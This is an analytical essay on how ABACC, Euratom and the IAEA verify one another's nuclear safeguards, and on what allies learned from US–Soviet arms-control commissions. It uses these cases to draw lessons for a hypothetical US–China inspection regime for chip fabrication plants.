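The IAEA's checks are based on the principle, stated in Article 1 of the Protocol, that ABACC and the IAEA must each reach an independent conclusion. Article 2(c) of the agreement requires the IAEA to verify the findings of the common accounting system with "independent measurements and observations". If the IAEA only read ABACC's accounts, it would learn of a cover-up only if ABACC made a mistake. IAEA inspectors can bring their own instruments, obtain duplicate samples, test the plant's scales and carry out some routine inspections without notice.

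Article 2(c) also tells the IAEA to take "due account" of how well the common system works. In practice, this affects how much inspecting the IAEA does. The agreement sets a ceiling for each plant, and for a plant that handles only low-enriched uranium the ceiling is:

inspection days per year = 100 + 0.4 × E

E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly output, measured in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Ten tonnes of uranium at 4 per cent come to 16 effective kilograms (10,000 × 0.04 × 0.04), so the IAEA could spend up to about 106 inspector-days a year at such a plant. The ceiling is 50 days for a power reactor and at least 450 for a plant that handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium.

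Below the ceiling, the IAEA bases how much it inspects partly on ABACC's performance. It considers whether ABACC reports promptly, whether its figures match the IAEA's own, and whether plant operators are independent of the people checking them. If ABACC performs well, the IAEA inspects the two countries less. If ABACC stops meeting the agreed conditions, a liaison committee of the four parties has to meet as soon as possible and can propose more IAEA inspection.

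Under Article 17 of the Protocol, the two agencies also save effort by taking samples together from the same randomly chosen items. If an operator has secretly filled five of a store's 100 uranium cylinders with something else, inspectors who test 20 at random have a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. That chance stays at 68 per cent when ABACC and the IAEA test the same 20, but it would rise to about 90 per cent if each agency tested its own random set of 20.

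Because the IAEA has its own portion of the same material, it is hard for ABACC to hide what it found, but the IAEA is unlikely to catch much that ABACC missed. In the earlier formula for clean reports, the second inspector therefore reduces concealment (c) more than it improves detection (d). This works only if the IAEA can be sure that the cylinders were chosen at random. Outside inspectors checking a few hundred lithography machines could count them all instead of sampling.

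### What the IAEA's Board can do

The IAEA's inspectors report to its director general, who reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board has two powers that the joint commission in the US–China example lacks.

Under Article 14 of the safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can call on ABACC (the two countries' joint inspection agency) or either government to take an "essential and urgent" step immediately, such as opening a building, even if the parties are still disputing whether the agreement requires it. Under Article 15, if the Board finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons, it can report this to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly and cut off IAEA assistance.

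Under Article 15, the Board can report a country to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA cannot rule out a diversion. It does not need proof that the country is building a bomb, so a government cannot avoid a report just by keeping inspectors out. A finding under Article 15 cannot go to the panel of five arbitrators that can hear other disputes. The Board has never made such a finding about Argentina or Brazil, and its members are governments with diplomatic and trade ties to protect, so nobody knows how firmly it would act.

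The IAEA may also request special inspections when ABACC's information is inadequate. To inspect a location outside the usual list, it needs the agreement of ABACC and the government concerned. If either refuses, the question goes to the Board or to arbitration, which would give the government time to move anything it was hiding.

### What other countries learn

Article 5 of the agreement forbids the IAEA to give other states the information it obtains under the agreement, so an official in Santiago or Berlin cannot get its inspectors' notes on a Brazilian plant. The IAEA may give its Board specific information the Board needs, and it may publish summaries only if the Board decides to and the country concerned agrees. It sends the detailed results back to ABACC.

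| Information | ABACC | IAEA | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of material in each area | Yes | Yes | No |
| ABACC's inspection reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| The IAEA's inspection results | Yes | Yes | No, unless the Board needs specific details |
| The IAEA's yearly conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Progress of talks on submarine fuel | Takes part | Takes part | Short reports |

Other governments mainly get a yearly conclusion from the IAEA that declared nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil remained in peaceful use. ABACC also publishes an annual report. The IAEA's conclusion is brief, but the agency takes its own measurements and answers to a Board on which other governments sit. If Japan's government received only a joint US–China statement, it would have neither independent measurements nor oversight by other governments to rely on.

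Under Article 8, Argentina and Brazil can also object to any inspector the IAEA proposes, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board. Safeguards agreements commonly give states this right, and a government may use it to keep out a suspected spy or an unusually stubborn inspector.

### Has ABACC been lenient?

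An obvious criticism of ABACC is that its inspectors belong to the industry they inspect. An Argentine engineer who causes trouble at a Brazilian plant can expect a Brazilian colleague to visit an Argentine plant soon afterwards. Officials from the two governments make up the commission that oversees the inspectors. Fernández and Peixoto themselves told Dunlap that ABACC is not a nuclear police force and that, unlike Euratom, it answers to national nuclear authorities.

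The directors defend ABACC by saying its inspectors know the technology better than the IAEA's do. Fernández said IAEA inspectors may examine plants whose details they do not know, while ABACC sends people who work with similar equipment. This is a good reason to expect competent inspections, but it does not address the worry that the inspectors, or their governments, might keep quiet about what they find.

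There is no public evidence that ABACC has ever known of a diversion and hidden it. According to NTI, ABACC confirmed in its annual report for 2014 that it had found no sign of diversion or non-compliance. ABACC's own assurance would be weak evidence by itself, but the IAEA has measured the same material and reached the same conclusion. To cover up a loss at a declared site, ABACC would have had to deceive the IAEA as well.

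The clean record may also simply mean that neither country has tried to cheat since 1991. If so, ABACC's inspectors have never had to choose between embarrassing a neighbour and keeping quiet. Three decades without a scandal show that the system can run smoothly, but not how it would work after a serious discovery.

The supervision seems to have been slightly lax. The Protocol requires the liaison committee to meet at least once a year, but NTI's chronology lists the committee's ninth meeting in June 2003 and its tenth in December 2008. A technical subcommittee met in between, and nothing suggests that either side was hiding anything, but a third country relying on the committee to settle problems could have waited more than five years for it to meet.

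### The screens at Resende

The best-known dispute over Brazilian inspections concerned a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, north-west of Rio de Janeiro. The plant uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. When IAEA inspectors prepared to bring the plant under safeguards in 2004, Brazil insisted on keeping the centrifuges behind panels, saying it had developed a better design and did not want foreigners to copy it.

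Liz Palmer and Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation group, were among the sharpest critics. In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, published in *Science* that October, they calculated that the plant's planned initial capacity could, if Brazil misused it, produce enough uranium for five or six warheads a year. They also questioned whether the panels were hiding a valuable invention or a design obtained abroad. Brazil denied that it intended to make weapons, and Colin Powell, then the American secretary of state, said during a visit that month that he had no concern about Brazil seeking them.

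Inspectors can verify a good deal at an enrichment plant without seeing a centrifuge. To make one tonne of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, a plant needs about nine tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, if the leftover material contains 0.3 per cent. The inspectors can weigh and sample what goes in and what comes out:

| | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
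|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium in | 9 tonnes | 0.711% | 64 kg |
| Enriched uranium out | 1 tonne | 4% | 40 kg |
| Leftover uranium out | 8 tonnes | 0.3% | 24 kg |

If an operator removes some of the enriched uranium, the last column no longer adds up. But the operator could bring in undeclared uranium through a hidden pipe, enrich it at night and take it out the same way, and the declared figures would still balance. The IAEA therefore had a strong reason to see the pipes, even if it did not need to see the machines.

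The compromise that Brazil and the IAEA reached in late 2004 roughly followed this logic. Inspectors got a better view of the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, but panels still covered the machines themselves. The plant formally opened in 2006.

Resende is evidence of resistance to wider access, not of concealment by ABACC. By most accounts, the Brazilian navy had used similar panels at Aramar for years, and ABACC's Argentine inspectors worked around them too. Brazil was therefore not showing Argentina what it hid from the IAEA. Still, the IAEA pressed in public for a better view, and Argentina did not. Argentina had less reason to press because it already knew Brazil's programme well and had its own nuclear secrets to protect.

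The dispute is also one of the more useful precedents for chip factories. Chinese inspectors at TSMC's Arizona plant would only need to see an EUV machine's serial number and be sure that no second machine was hidden behind the screen.

### The missing Additional Protocols

The larger complaint about Argentina and Brazil is about places that inspectors do not visit. Routine IAEA inspections under the Quadripartite Agreement cover agreed points inside declared plants. An Additional Protocol would also let the IAEA test for traces of nuclear material at undeclared locations. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich point out in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* that without one, the IAEA can conclude only that declared material has remained in peaceful use. It cannot give credible assurance that there is no undeclared material.

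The IAEA's yearly conclusion for Argentina and Brazil covers only "declared" nuclear material. South Korea has an Additional Protocol, and every year since 2007 the IAEA has concluded that "all" nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* recounts.

According to Jonas et al., Brazil argues against an Additional Protocol partly on grounds of fairness. The NPT obliges the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and Brazil objects to accepting new inspections while they keep their weapons. It also argues that a protocol would cost money and hold back its nuclear industry, and that mutual inspections already offer more assurance than an ordinary safeguards agreement. Argentina has generally seemed less hostile to a protocol but reluctant to accept one before Brazil does.

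Some critics have read Brazil's refusal as a sign of a weapons programme. In 2010 Hans Rühle, a former head of planning at the German defence ministry, asked in *Der Spiegel* whether Brazil was developing a bomb. He cited Brazil's nuclear past, its submarine plans and its limits on inspectors. None of these shows that a weapons programme exists, and many states without one protect military and commercial secrets. But ABACC cannot dispel the suspicion, because it and the IAEA mainly check what Brazil has declared. Inspecting a declared list of lithography machines would likewise do little to rule out undeclared ones.

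### What the suppliers accepted in 2011

In June 2011, after seven years of debate, the NSG tightened its rules on exporting technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Under the new rule, a buyer should have an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", apply safeguards with the IAEA that include a "regional accounting and control arrangement" approved by the IAEA's Board. The NSG wrote this alternative only for Argentina and Brazil.

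NTI describes the NSG's decision as recognising the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to an Additional Protocol. Jonas and colleagues disagree. They read the decision as accepting that mutual inspection adds something to ordinary IAEA safeguards, but not that it is equivalent to a protocol. One of them, Goorevich, knew the negotiations from the inside because he chaired the NSG's consultative group. With the words "pending this", the suppliers expressed a hope that Argentina and Brazil would eventually sign a protocol.

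Jonas and his co-authors attribute the suppliers' confidence to circumstances specific to Argentina and Brazil. Both countries already had enrichment and reprocessing technology, and no problem had come up under their agreement. A new regional arrangement without that history might not receive the same treatment. They also state that the ABACC arrangements alone do not give the assurance that the international community expects, and that only the IAEA can provide it.

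Politics probably helped too. The NSG decides by consensus, and Argentina and Brazil were both members by 2011, so either could have blocked a rule that shut them out. Third countries should therefore not assume that the exception was a purely technical judgment of ABACC. The suppliers also accepted a system that the IAEA was checking, so they have never had to decide whether to trust mutual inspection without an outside check.

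### Brazil's submarine fuel

Brazil is now testing a gap that has been in the agreement since 1991. Article 13 allows a country to take nuclear material out of normal safeguards while the material powers a submarine or a prototype reactor for one. Brazil has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since the late 1970s. It plans to arm the submarine only with conventional torpedoes, but a submarine carries its fuel out of inspectors' reach for long periods.

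Under Article 13, Brazil must first inform the IAEA through ABACC and promise not to use the submarine fuel for weapons. The two sides then agree on when the special procedures begin and end and on what Brazil will report. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material, and normal safeguards resume as soon as the fuel moves to another nuclear use. But the arrangement cannot require the IAEA to approve the submarine or learn classified details about it. The main difficulty is showing that the fuel is still in the submarine without revealing how the reactor works.

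The IAEA and Brazil began technical talks on these procedures in May 2022 (IAEA 2023). A year later Brazil sent the IAEA preliminary information, through ABACC, about the facilities it planned to build. The three parties had met four more times by November 2024 (IAEA 2024). The talks were still going on in November 2026, and Korea JoongAng Daily reported that no country had yet concluded such an arrangement. Australia and South Korea are negotiating their own, so what Brazil obtains could influence what they ask for.

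Brazil's position has not softened much. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, said in an interview in Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026) that Brazil could not make concessions that compromised its defence. He opposes an Additional Protocol, which some people at the IAEA favour as a way forward. The newspaper also reports that IAEA director general Rafael Grossi called for strict inspections in 2024 and that the talks have no deadline.

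Delays to the submarine have made the arrangement somewhat less urgent. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the navy now expects it in 2038, 13 years late. But Article 13 also covers prototypes, and the navy is assembling a land-based version of the reactor at Iperó, in the state of São Paulo. Rabello wants it running within five years, so Brazil may need the arrangement long before it launches the submarine.

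Other countries follow this through the IAEA's occasional reports and the Board's meetings. In November 2025 Japan's delegate told the Board that the technical talks had sped up and that the IAEA was regularly checking the design of the facilities, and he restated Japan's support for Additional Protocols, according to *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント* (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2025). Australia's statement, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna), welcomed Brazil's cooperation with ABACC and the IAEA but also defended every member state's right to hold confidential talks with the agency, a right Australia needs for its own submarines.

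The US and China would probably want a similar exemption for fabs that make military chips. The Brazilian talks suggest that its terms could take years to settle, and that other governments would mostly see summaries of them.

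## How Europe's own inspectors came to be checked from outside

Argentina and Brazil had IAEA inspectors working alongside their own within three years of founding ABACC. Euratom's treaty came into force in 1958, but the agreement that let the IAEA check Euratom's inspections took effect only in 1977, 19 years later. In the meantime, the Soviet Union accused the Europeans of inspecting themselves, Japan refused to accept stricter inspections than Euratom's, and American officials found they could not tell whether Euratom's inspections worked.

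Euratom was a much stronger body than any the United States and China are likely to create. It had permanent staff, legal powers over companies and the backing of a court, but governments outside it still wanted the IAEA to check its inspections.

### The 1958 bargain with Washington

In the 1950s the United States was the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, and it normally kept the right to inspect what it exported. Euratom's six founding members (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) wanted American reactors and enriched uranium without American inspectors. The six feared for their commercial secrets and resented getting stricter terms than Britain or Canada. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) recounts that American negotiators became convinced Euratom would break off the talks rather than let either the United States or the IAEA inspect.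 They gave way, and the 1958 cooperation agreement left inspections to Euratom.

Washington was generous because it wanted Western Europe to unite, trusted the six governments, and liked the idea of a joint body that would keep watch on West Germany. But American officials worried that Japan and others would ask for the same treatment. Sterling Cole, the American who was the IAEA's first director general, complained that his country was sorting others into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

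The agreement still provided for frequent consultation and for visits in both directions to confirm that the controls worked. But Ozga writes that Euratom tried to keep the Americans at its headquarters, where they could study its methods but not its records or inspection reports. It refused to let them compare the material in a plant with the figures in its books, saying such visits infringed its sovereignty. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge how effective Euratom's safeguards were.

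The United States was Euratom's ally and main supplier, had helped shape its safeguards, and had a written right to check them, but it still could not find out what it wanted to know. If the US–China agreement promised only to "consult" the Japanese and Dutch governments about inspections, those governments would start from a weaker position than the United States did in 1958.

### Moscow objects to "self-monitoring"

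The arrangement became an international issue when the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the NPT and had to decide who would verify it. An American draft of August 1965 proposed safeguards by the IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", by which Washington meant Euratom's.

Moscow wanted only the IAEA to carry out inspections. Its main worry was a West German bomb, and it saw Euratom as a group of NATO members with West Germany among its leaders. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, writes in his history of the talks, *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), that the Soviet side dismissed the American proposal in late 1966 as an attempt to apply "self-monitoring" to German reactors.

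West Germany and Italy resisted just as firmly. According to George Bunn, who negotiated for the United States, they did not want IAEA inspectors who might be Soviet nationals, and they were not sure they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday (*Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, 2006). Max Kohnstamm, a Euratom official, had already told the Americans in 1958 that IAEA inspection would invite in neighbours "whom neither of us trust". Industry also objected that, because the nuclear powers would face no inspections under the treaty, their companies could learn German secrets through the IAEA and reveal none of their own.

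American officials gradually came to see the Soviet point. In December 1966 William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told President Johnson that Moscow would not accept Euratom's procedures because they amounted to American allies inspecting one another. A White House memorandum warned that other blocs would copy the idea and set up a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom". Japan, which belonged to no such group, also objected.

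Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, said in a television interview quoted by Timerbaev that he had no doubt Euratom's safeguards would prevent abuse, but he did not know how to convince 120 other countries. He was distinguishing between whether an inspectorate does its job well and whether outsiders can know that it does, two questions the Europeans kept conflating.

### The bookkeeper and the accountant

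The idea that eventually ended the deadlock came from the deputy director of Foster's agency. In Bunn's account, Euratom's inspectors would work day to day like a company's own bookkeepers, and IAEA inspectors would periodically check their work like outside accountants. Euratom could keep its inspectorate, and outsiders would not have to rely on its word alone.

When the Americans presented the comparison to European experts, some showed interest and others disliked it. In March 1967 Foster offered a version that gave Euratom and the IAEA three years to agree on how the IAEA would verify Euratom's system. If they failed, IAEA safeguards would apply in full. The West German government rejected that too.

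Two negotiators then found wording that postponed the argument. On a trip into the mountains above Lake Geneva, Timerbaev suggested to Bunn that countries might accept IAEA safeguards in groups as well as individually. Latin America's Treaty of Tlatelolco, which already allowed joint agreements with the IAEA, was a neutral precedent. Neither man had permission to change his country's position, so each delegation told its own capital that the other side had drafted the text. The trick nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow and the Soviet foreign minister each credited the draft to the other's side.

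Article III of the NPT reached the Geneva disarmament conference in January 1968. It obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, "either individually or together with other States". The treaty never names Euratom, but the phrase "or together with other States" was included for its benefit. Moscow got what it cared about most, since every West German plant would come under an agreement with the IAEA. The Europeans kept their inspectorate and could bargain as a bloc. The treaty did not settle how much the IAEA's inspectors would be able to see.

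Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons delayed ratifying the NPT until they had terms they liked for outside checks on Euratom's inspectors. France, which had no intention of signing the treaty, argued that any IAEA role in Euratom's safeguards would violate the Euratom treaty. According to the CIA's *The IAEA Enters a New Era* (1971), France hoped to exchange its consent for freeing its own civil plants even from Euratom inspection.

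By early 1972 the IAEA's staff had more or less offered to limit the agency's routine work to verifying Euratom's records, without inspecting the plants, according to the CIA's *IAEA-EURATOM* (1972). Inspectors who check only records can find figures that don't add up, but they can't tell whether the recorded material exists. West German industrialists had pressed for this limit because they thought thorough inspections would put them at a disadvantage against French competitors. Japan would ratify only if its own terms were no more burdensome than Euratom's.

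### What the IAEA could see under INFCIRC/193

The final agreement, signed in April 1973 and published by the IAEA as INFCIRC/193, gave the IAEA more than access to the ledger. Article 3, like the later ABACC agreement, requires the IAEA to take its own measurements but also to take into account how well the regional system works. Article 4 requires the parties to avoid "unnecessary duplication". The two articles are in tension because the most convincing way to check a measurement is to repeat it.

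A protocol attached to the agreement was designed mostly to avoid duplication. Euratom sends the IAEA its accounts, much as ABACC does, and IAEA inspectors come at the same time as Euratom's. Under the protocol, IAEA inspectors are to watch Euratom's inspectors work wherever that is enough to meet the IAEA's goals. They may do more where the parties have agreed beforehand, or where something urgent and unforeseen comes up. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, reads the arrangement as giving the IAEA a right to be present and observe at routine inspections, while Euratom keeps general control and draws up the schedule (Nuclear Energy Agency, *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114*, 2026).

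The agreement also dealt with the old fear of Soviet inspectors. The Europeans could refuse inspectors the IAEA proposed, as Argentina and Brazil later could, so West Germany could turn down a Soviet national.

The IAEA and Euratom began with two ways of working. They used the first, observation, at plants that handled only natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium. The IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, and they followed the Euratom inspectors around. An IAEA inspector could watch a Euratom inspector weigh a cylinder and write down the reading, but did not weigh it. This made it hard for Euratom to hide a shortage it had found, but did less to reveal what its inspectors had failed to look for.

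At enrichment plants, and at plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium that had not yet been in a reactor, Euratom and IAEA inspectors worked in joint teams. There the IAEA took part in the measurements instead of only watching them. The teams were meant to save effort, but the two bodies systematically duplicated routine work. Mildenstein considers this a needless expense, as one might expect from an official of the body being checked. But part of the expense paid for a second set of figures, which was the reason a suspicious government outside Euratom would want the IAEA there.

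### One job, one person

In April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and the European energy commissioner replaced both methods with the New Partnership Approach. Its main rule was "one-job-one-person", meaning that if one inspector could do a task alone, only one would do it, and the other body would rely on the result. To keep their conclusions independent, each body decides for itself which tasks it needs done and checks the quality of the other's work. They also share laboratories, train inspectors and buy equipment together, and use instruments in place of people where they can.

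How much independence survives depends on the quality checks. Suppose that the IAEA repeats one in ten of Euratom's tasks, picks them at random, and gives no hint of which they will be. If Euratom's inspectors have falsified k results, the chance that the IAEA repeats at least one of them is roughly:

chance of discovery = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

The chance of catching at least one false result is 10 per cent if there is one, 27 per cent if there are three and 88 per cent if there are 20. Random checks therefore usually expose inspectors who are habitually lenient but would probably miss a single favour. Habitual leniency was the main problem among the auditors in Gujarat, where re-checks worked well. A government that wanted to hide three EUV machines would need only three false entries.

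| Way of working | Who did the checking | What the IAEA saw for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, until 1992 | Euratom, with IAEA inspectors watching | Euratom's inspectors at work |
| Joint teams, until 1992 | Both bodies together | Measurements at the most sensitive plants |
| New Partnership Approach, since 1992 | One inspector per task, from either body | Its own tasks, plus quality checks on Euratom's |
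| Additional Protocol, since 2004 | The IAEA | Buildings and places that the accounts may leave out |

The IAEA gained most from the last of these steps, when an Additional Protocol came into force on 30 April 2004 for Euratom's members without nuclear weapons. The protocol covers matters that the Euratom treaty does not. IAEA inspectors can now ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at less than two hours' notice. They also take samples to look for undeclared material, which Euratom does not routinely do. Mildenstein writes that in this kind of work Euratom does little more than pass information from the member states to the IAEA.

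The outside inspectors also arrive unannounced more often. Euratom's inspectors carried out 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021, some of them at the IAEA's request. IAEA inspectors also made a few unannounced visits of their own without telling the Commission beforehand. The Commission is not entirely comfortable with this. In her Nuclear Energy Agency article, Mildenstein calls it legally complex to apply "one-job-one-person" with no Euratom involvement and urges caution. A government outside the European Union would probably value most the visits that Euratom did not know about in advance.

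### The uranium that never reached Genoa

Euratom's most embarrassing loss happened before the IAEA had any right to check its work. In November 1968 a freighter called the *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate. The drums were labelled "Plumbat", which suggested lead. A small West German chemical company had bought the uranium from a Belgian supplier and said that a paint firm in Milan would process it. Antwerp and Genoa were both inside the Community, so the shipment looked like an ordinary internal transfer, and Euratom approved it.

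The ship turned up in Turkey some weeks later with an empty hold. By most accounts the uranium had gone to Israel, which has never confirmed this. After some months, Euratom's officials noticed that nobody in Italy had received the cargo. Inquiries followed, but the public heard nothing until the spring of 1977, when Paul Leventhal, a former US Senate aide, described the affair at a conference in Salzburg.

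Euratom's accounts did reveal the loss, but far too late to stop the ship. The eight years of silence are more damaging for the present question. There is no evidence that an inspector took a bribe or looked away. Officials and governments knew that a large amount of uranium had disappeared from Euratom's care, had every reason to be embarrassed, and told no outsider who could have objected. During those same years, the Europeans were telling the rest of the world that their safeguards were good enough to need no outside checks.

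INFCIRC/193 would not have helped the IAEA much in catching the theft. IAEA safeguards under the NPT apply in full only at a later stage of processing uranium into fuel, whereas Euratom's rules cover it from the ore onwards. The Additional Protocol partly fills this gap. The Community now has to tell the IAEA about larger holdings and movements of uranium at the earlier stages, generally above ten tonnes, including transfers between member states. A 200-tonne shipment from Antwerp to Genoa would therefore appear in the IAEA's records, and the agency could ask where it was.

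Lithography machines would also be easiest to lose track of in transit. Even if a party truthfully reports that a machine is leaving Shanghai for Wuhan, an inspector has to be in Wuhan to confirm that it arrives.

### The undeclared material in Portugal

A more recent case shows how the system works with the IAEA involved. According to Mildenstein, IAEA inspectors using their wider access under the Additional Protocol found undeclared nuclear material in a member state. The IAEA passed the information on but took no enforcement action itself, and the Commission issued a warning in June 2021.

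The warning went to the Instituto Superior Técnico's nuclear research centre near Lisbon. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021 pursuant to Article 83* (2021), the centre had failed to give the Commission a correct and complete description of its installation in time, and it lacked an accounting system that could report all its nuclear material. The Commission gave the centre three months to report what it had done to correct these failures.

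Mildenstein doubts that anyone had diverted any of the material. The operator had earlier reported it as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, so it had dropped out of the accounts, but it was still on the site, badly stored. The same could easily happen with a lithography machine that a fab lists as scrapped but keeps in a back hall. Inspectors working from the list of machines in service would not look for it.

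Nothing public suggests that Euratom's inspectors knew about the material and kept quiet, so they probably missed it rather than chose to be lenient. They were checking accounts that no longer contained it, while the IAEA used its right to look around the buildings. This is the best evidence from Europe that an outside check can find something new even when a competent inspectorate has worked there for decades.

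It also shows how little a reader outside the system learns. The published decision names the centre and the rules it broke, but omits the amount of material involved and any mention of the IAEA. Without Mildenstein's footnote, a foreign official could easily conclude that Euratom had found the problem by itself.

### Powers that the IAEA does not have

Defenders of Euratom have a good answer to the charge of self-inspection. The member states gave up control over safeguards in 1958, and Euratom can enforce its rules in ways the IAEA cannot. Operators report directly to the Commission, and their governments have no right to intervene. The Commission must consult a member state only before an inspector's first assignment there. After that, the inspector may at any time enter any place with material or equipment under safeguards. If an inspector is refused entry, the Commission can ask the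 president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days.

The Commission can also punish companies, with penalties that range from a warning, through the loss of financial or technical help, to putting a plant under outside administration and taking away its nuclear material. If a member state breaks the rules, the Commission can set it a deadline and then go directly to the court. The IAEA has no court for disputes with a state, and nobody has ever used the arbitration panels that its agreements provide for. It can report a state to the UN Security Council, but that would be far too severe a response to untidy records at a research centre.

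The Commission has used its powers sparingly. Mildenstein lists eight penalties between 1990 and 2006, seven of them warnings. In the eighth, in 1990, the Commission put a German fuel company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration. The company challenged the decision in court and lost. The Commission also issued warnings in the two members with nuclear weapons. In 2006 it formally warned the operator of Sellafield in England about its accounting, as Nuclear Engineering International's *EU issues warning to BNG* reported. It never published two of the other warnings, to a plant at Cadarache in France and to Harwell in Britain.

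Euratom has used these powers more successfully against companies than against a determined member government. The treaty exempts material that a state is specially processing for defence, and France read that exemption as broadly as it could. The Commission wanted to inspect every French installation except those actually making weapons. According to Ozga, France refused in 1961 to let it into the plutonium plant at Marcoule or the planned enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, and treated both as part of a separate "defence cycle". If Washington and Beijing exempted military fabs, they would have no court to decide where the exemption ended.

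These powers also do not help a government in Moscow or Tokyo find out what the Commission knows, so they do not solve Rusk's problem.

### Many members or two rivals

Euratom differs from mutual inspection between two powers in ways that mostly make it more trustworthy. Under mutual inspection, American inspectors would answer to a government whose own fabs were under Chinese inspection. A Euratom inspector who finds a shortage of nuclear material in Italy reports to the Commission, which has no reactors to protect, so Italy cannot retaliate with a finding against it.

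More members also make a secret harder to keep. In Euratom, if a member state ignores the Commission's deadline, any other member state concerned can take it to court, even if the Commission would rather let the matter drop. If each government that knew of a breach had a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, and each decided independently, two governments would both stay silent 81 per cent of the time, and six would all stay silent only 53 per cent of the time. The Plumbat affair is a reason not to rely too heavily on this calculation, because governments in the same organisation share an interest in its reputation and so do not decide independently.

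This shared interest worried the Soviet Union. Two rivals have an advantage here, because the United States and China would have no common reputation to protect and no alliance to hold together. Any reason to cover for each other would come from a particular bargain and could disappear when that bargain ended.

Timerbaev writes that Soviet officials expected France, Belgium and the Netherlands to watch West Germany closely within Euratom, because none of them wanted it to have nuclear weapons. Supporters of US–China inspection would make the same argument, that a country inspects carefully when it fears the country it is inspecting. The Soviet officials accepted this as a reason to let Euratom keep inspecting, but they still insisted that the IAEA check the results.

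The Soviet Union, Japan and the United States could insist on outside checks because West Germany and its partners needed American fuel for their reactors and wanted a place in the new treaty. Timerbaev reports that during the dispute Washington claimed to have stopped a shipment for West German power plants. A third country that wanted to check a US–China agreement for itself would have to find something that both powers needed as much.

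## What allies learned from US–Soviet and US–Russian inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with the treaties that limited their own nuclear missiles, and never let an outside body do so. The West German, Dutch and Japanese governments relied mostly on what the United States told them, and generally believed it. But after Russia began breaking the treaty that mattered most to Europe, the United States took at least five years to tell its NATO allies what it suspected, and the alliance took almost five more to agree.

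### A commission that met in private

The first agreements the United States and the Soviet Union signed to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, involved no inspectors. Each side monitored the other with satellites and other remote sensors, which treaties call national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other side's sensors. If something looked wrong, either side could raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a small body of American and Soviet officials that met in Geneva.

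The US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission is the closest precedent for the joint commission in the US–China example. Its rules required it to meet in private and to publish nothing about its proceedings unless both sides agreed. The minutes of one meeting, in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), were secret until December 2003.

The United States may never have raised many of its suspicions with the Soviets in Geneva. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, American officials first analysed the intelligence, and a National Security Council working group then sent recommendations to the president, who decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow.

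Privacy helped the two sides fix small problems. In 1976 the Soviet Union missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers. Its officials admitted this in the commission, promised to finish by June, and did. The United States shrank the shelters it put over missile silos during construction after Soviet officials complained that they blocked the view from above. A short history in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* credits the commission with clearing up such doubts. Allies would have welcomed the results, but they had no right to know there had been a problem.

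Washington regularly briefed Britain and other NATO members on the missile negotiations, but this did not amount to sharing its records on compliance. A fuller account came out in 1978, when critics were accusing the U.S. government of hiding Soviet cheating and the State Department sent Congress a report on the disputes. A U.S. Senate hearing record reprints a version from July 1979. The government needed senators' votes for its next treaty with Moscow, so allies learned more because of a domestic argument than because Washington had a duty to inform them.

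The commission handled a serious breach much worse. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Washington publicly accused Moscow of a violation the next year. In 1985 Soviet negotiators offered to stop building the radar if the United States stopped modernising two of its own, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Washington refused the deal, which would have halted a Soviet breach in exchange for halting work on Danish and British territory. Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989.

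### Soviet inspectors on allied soil

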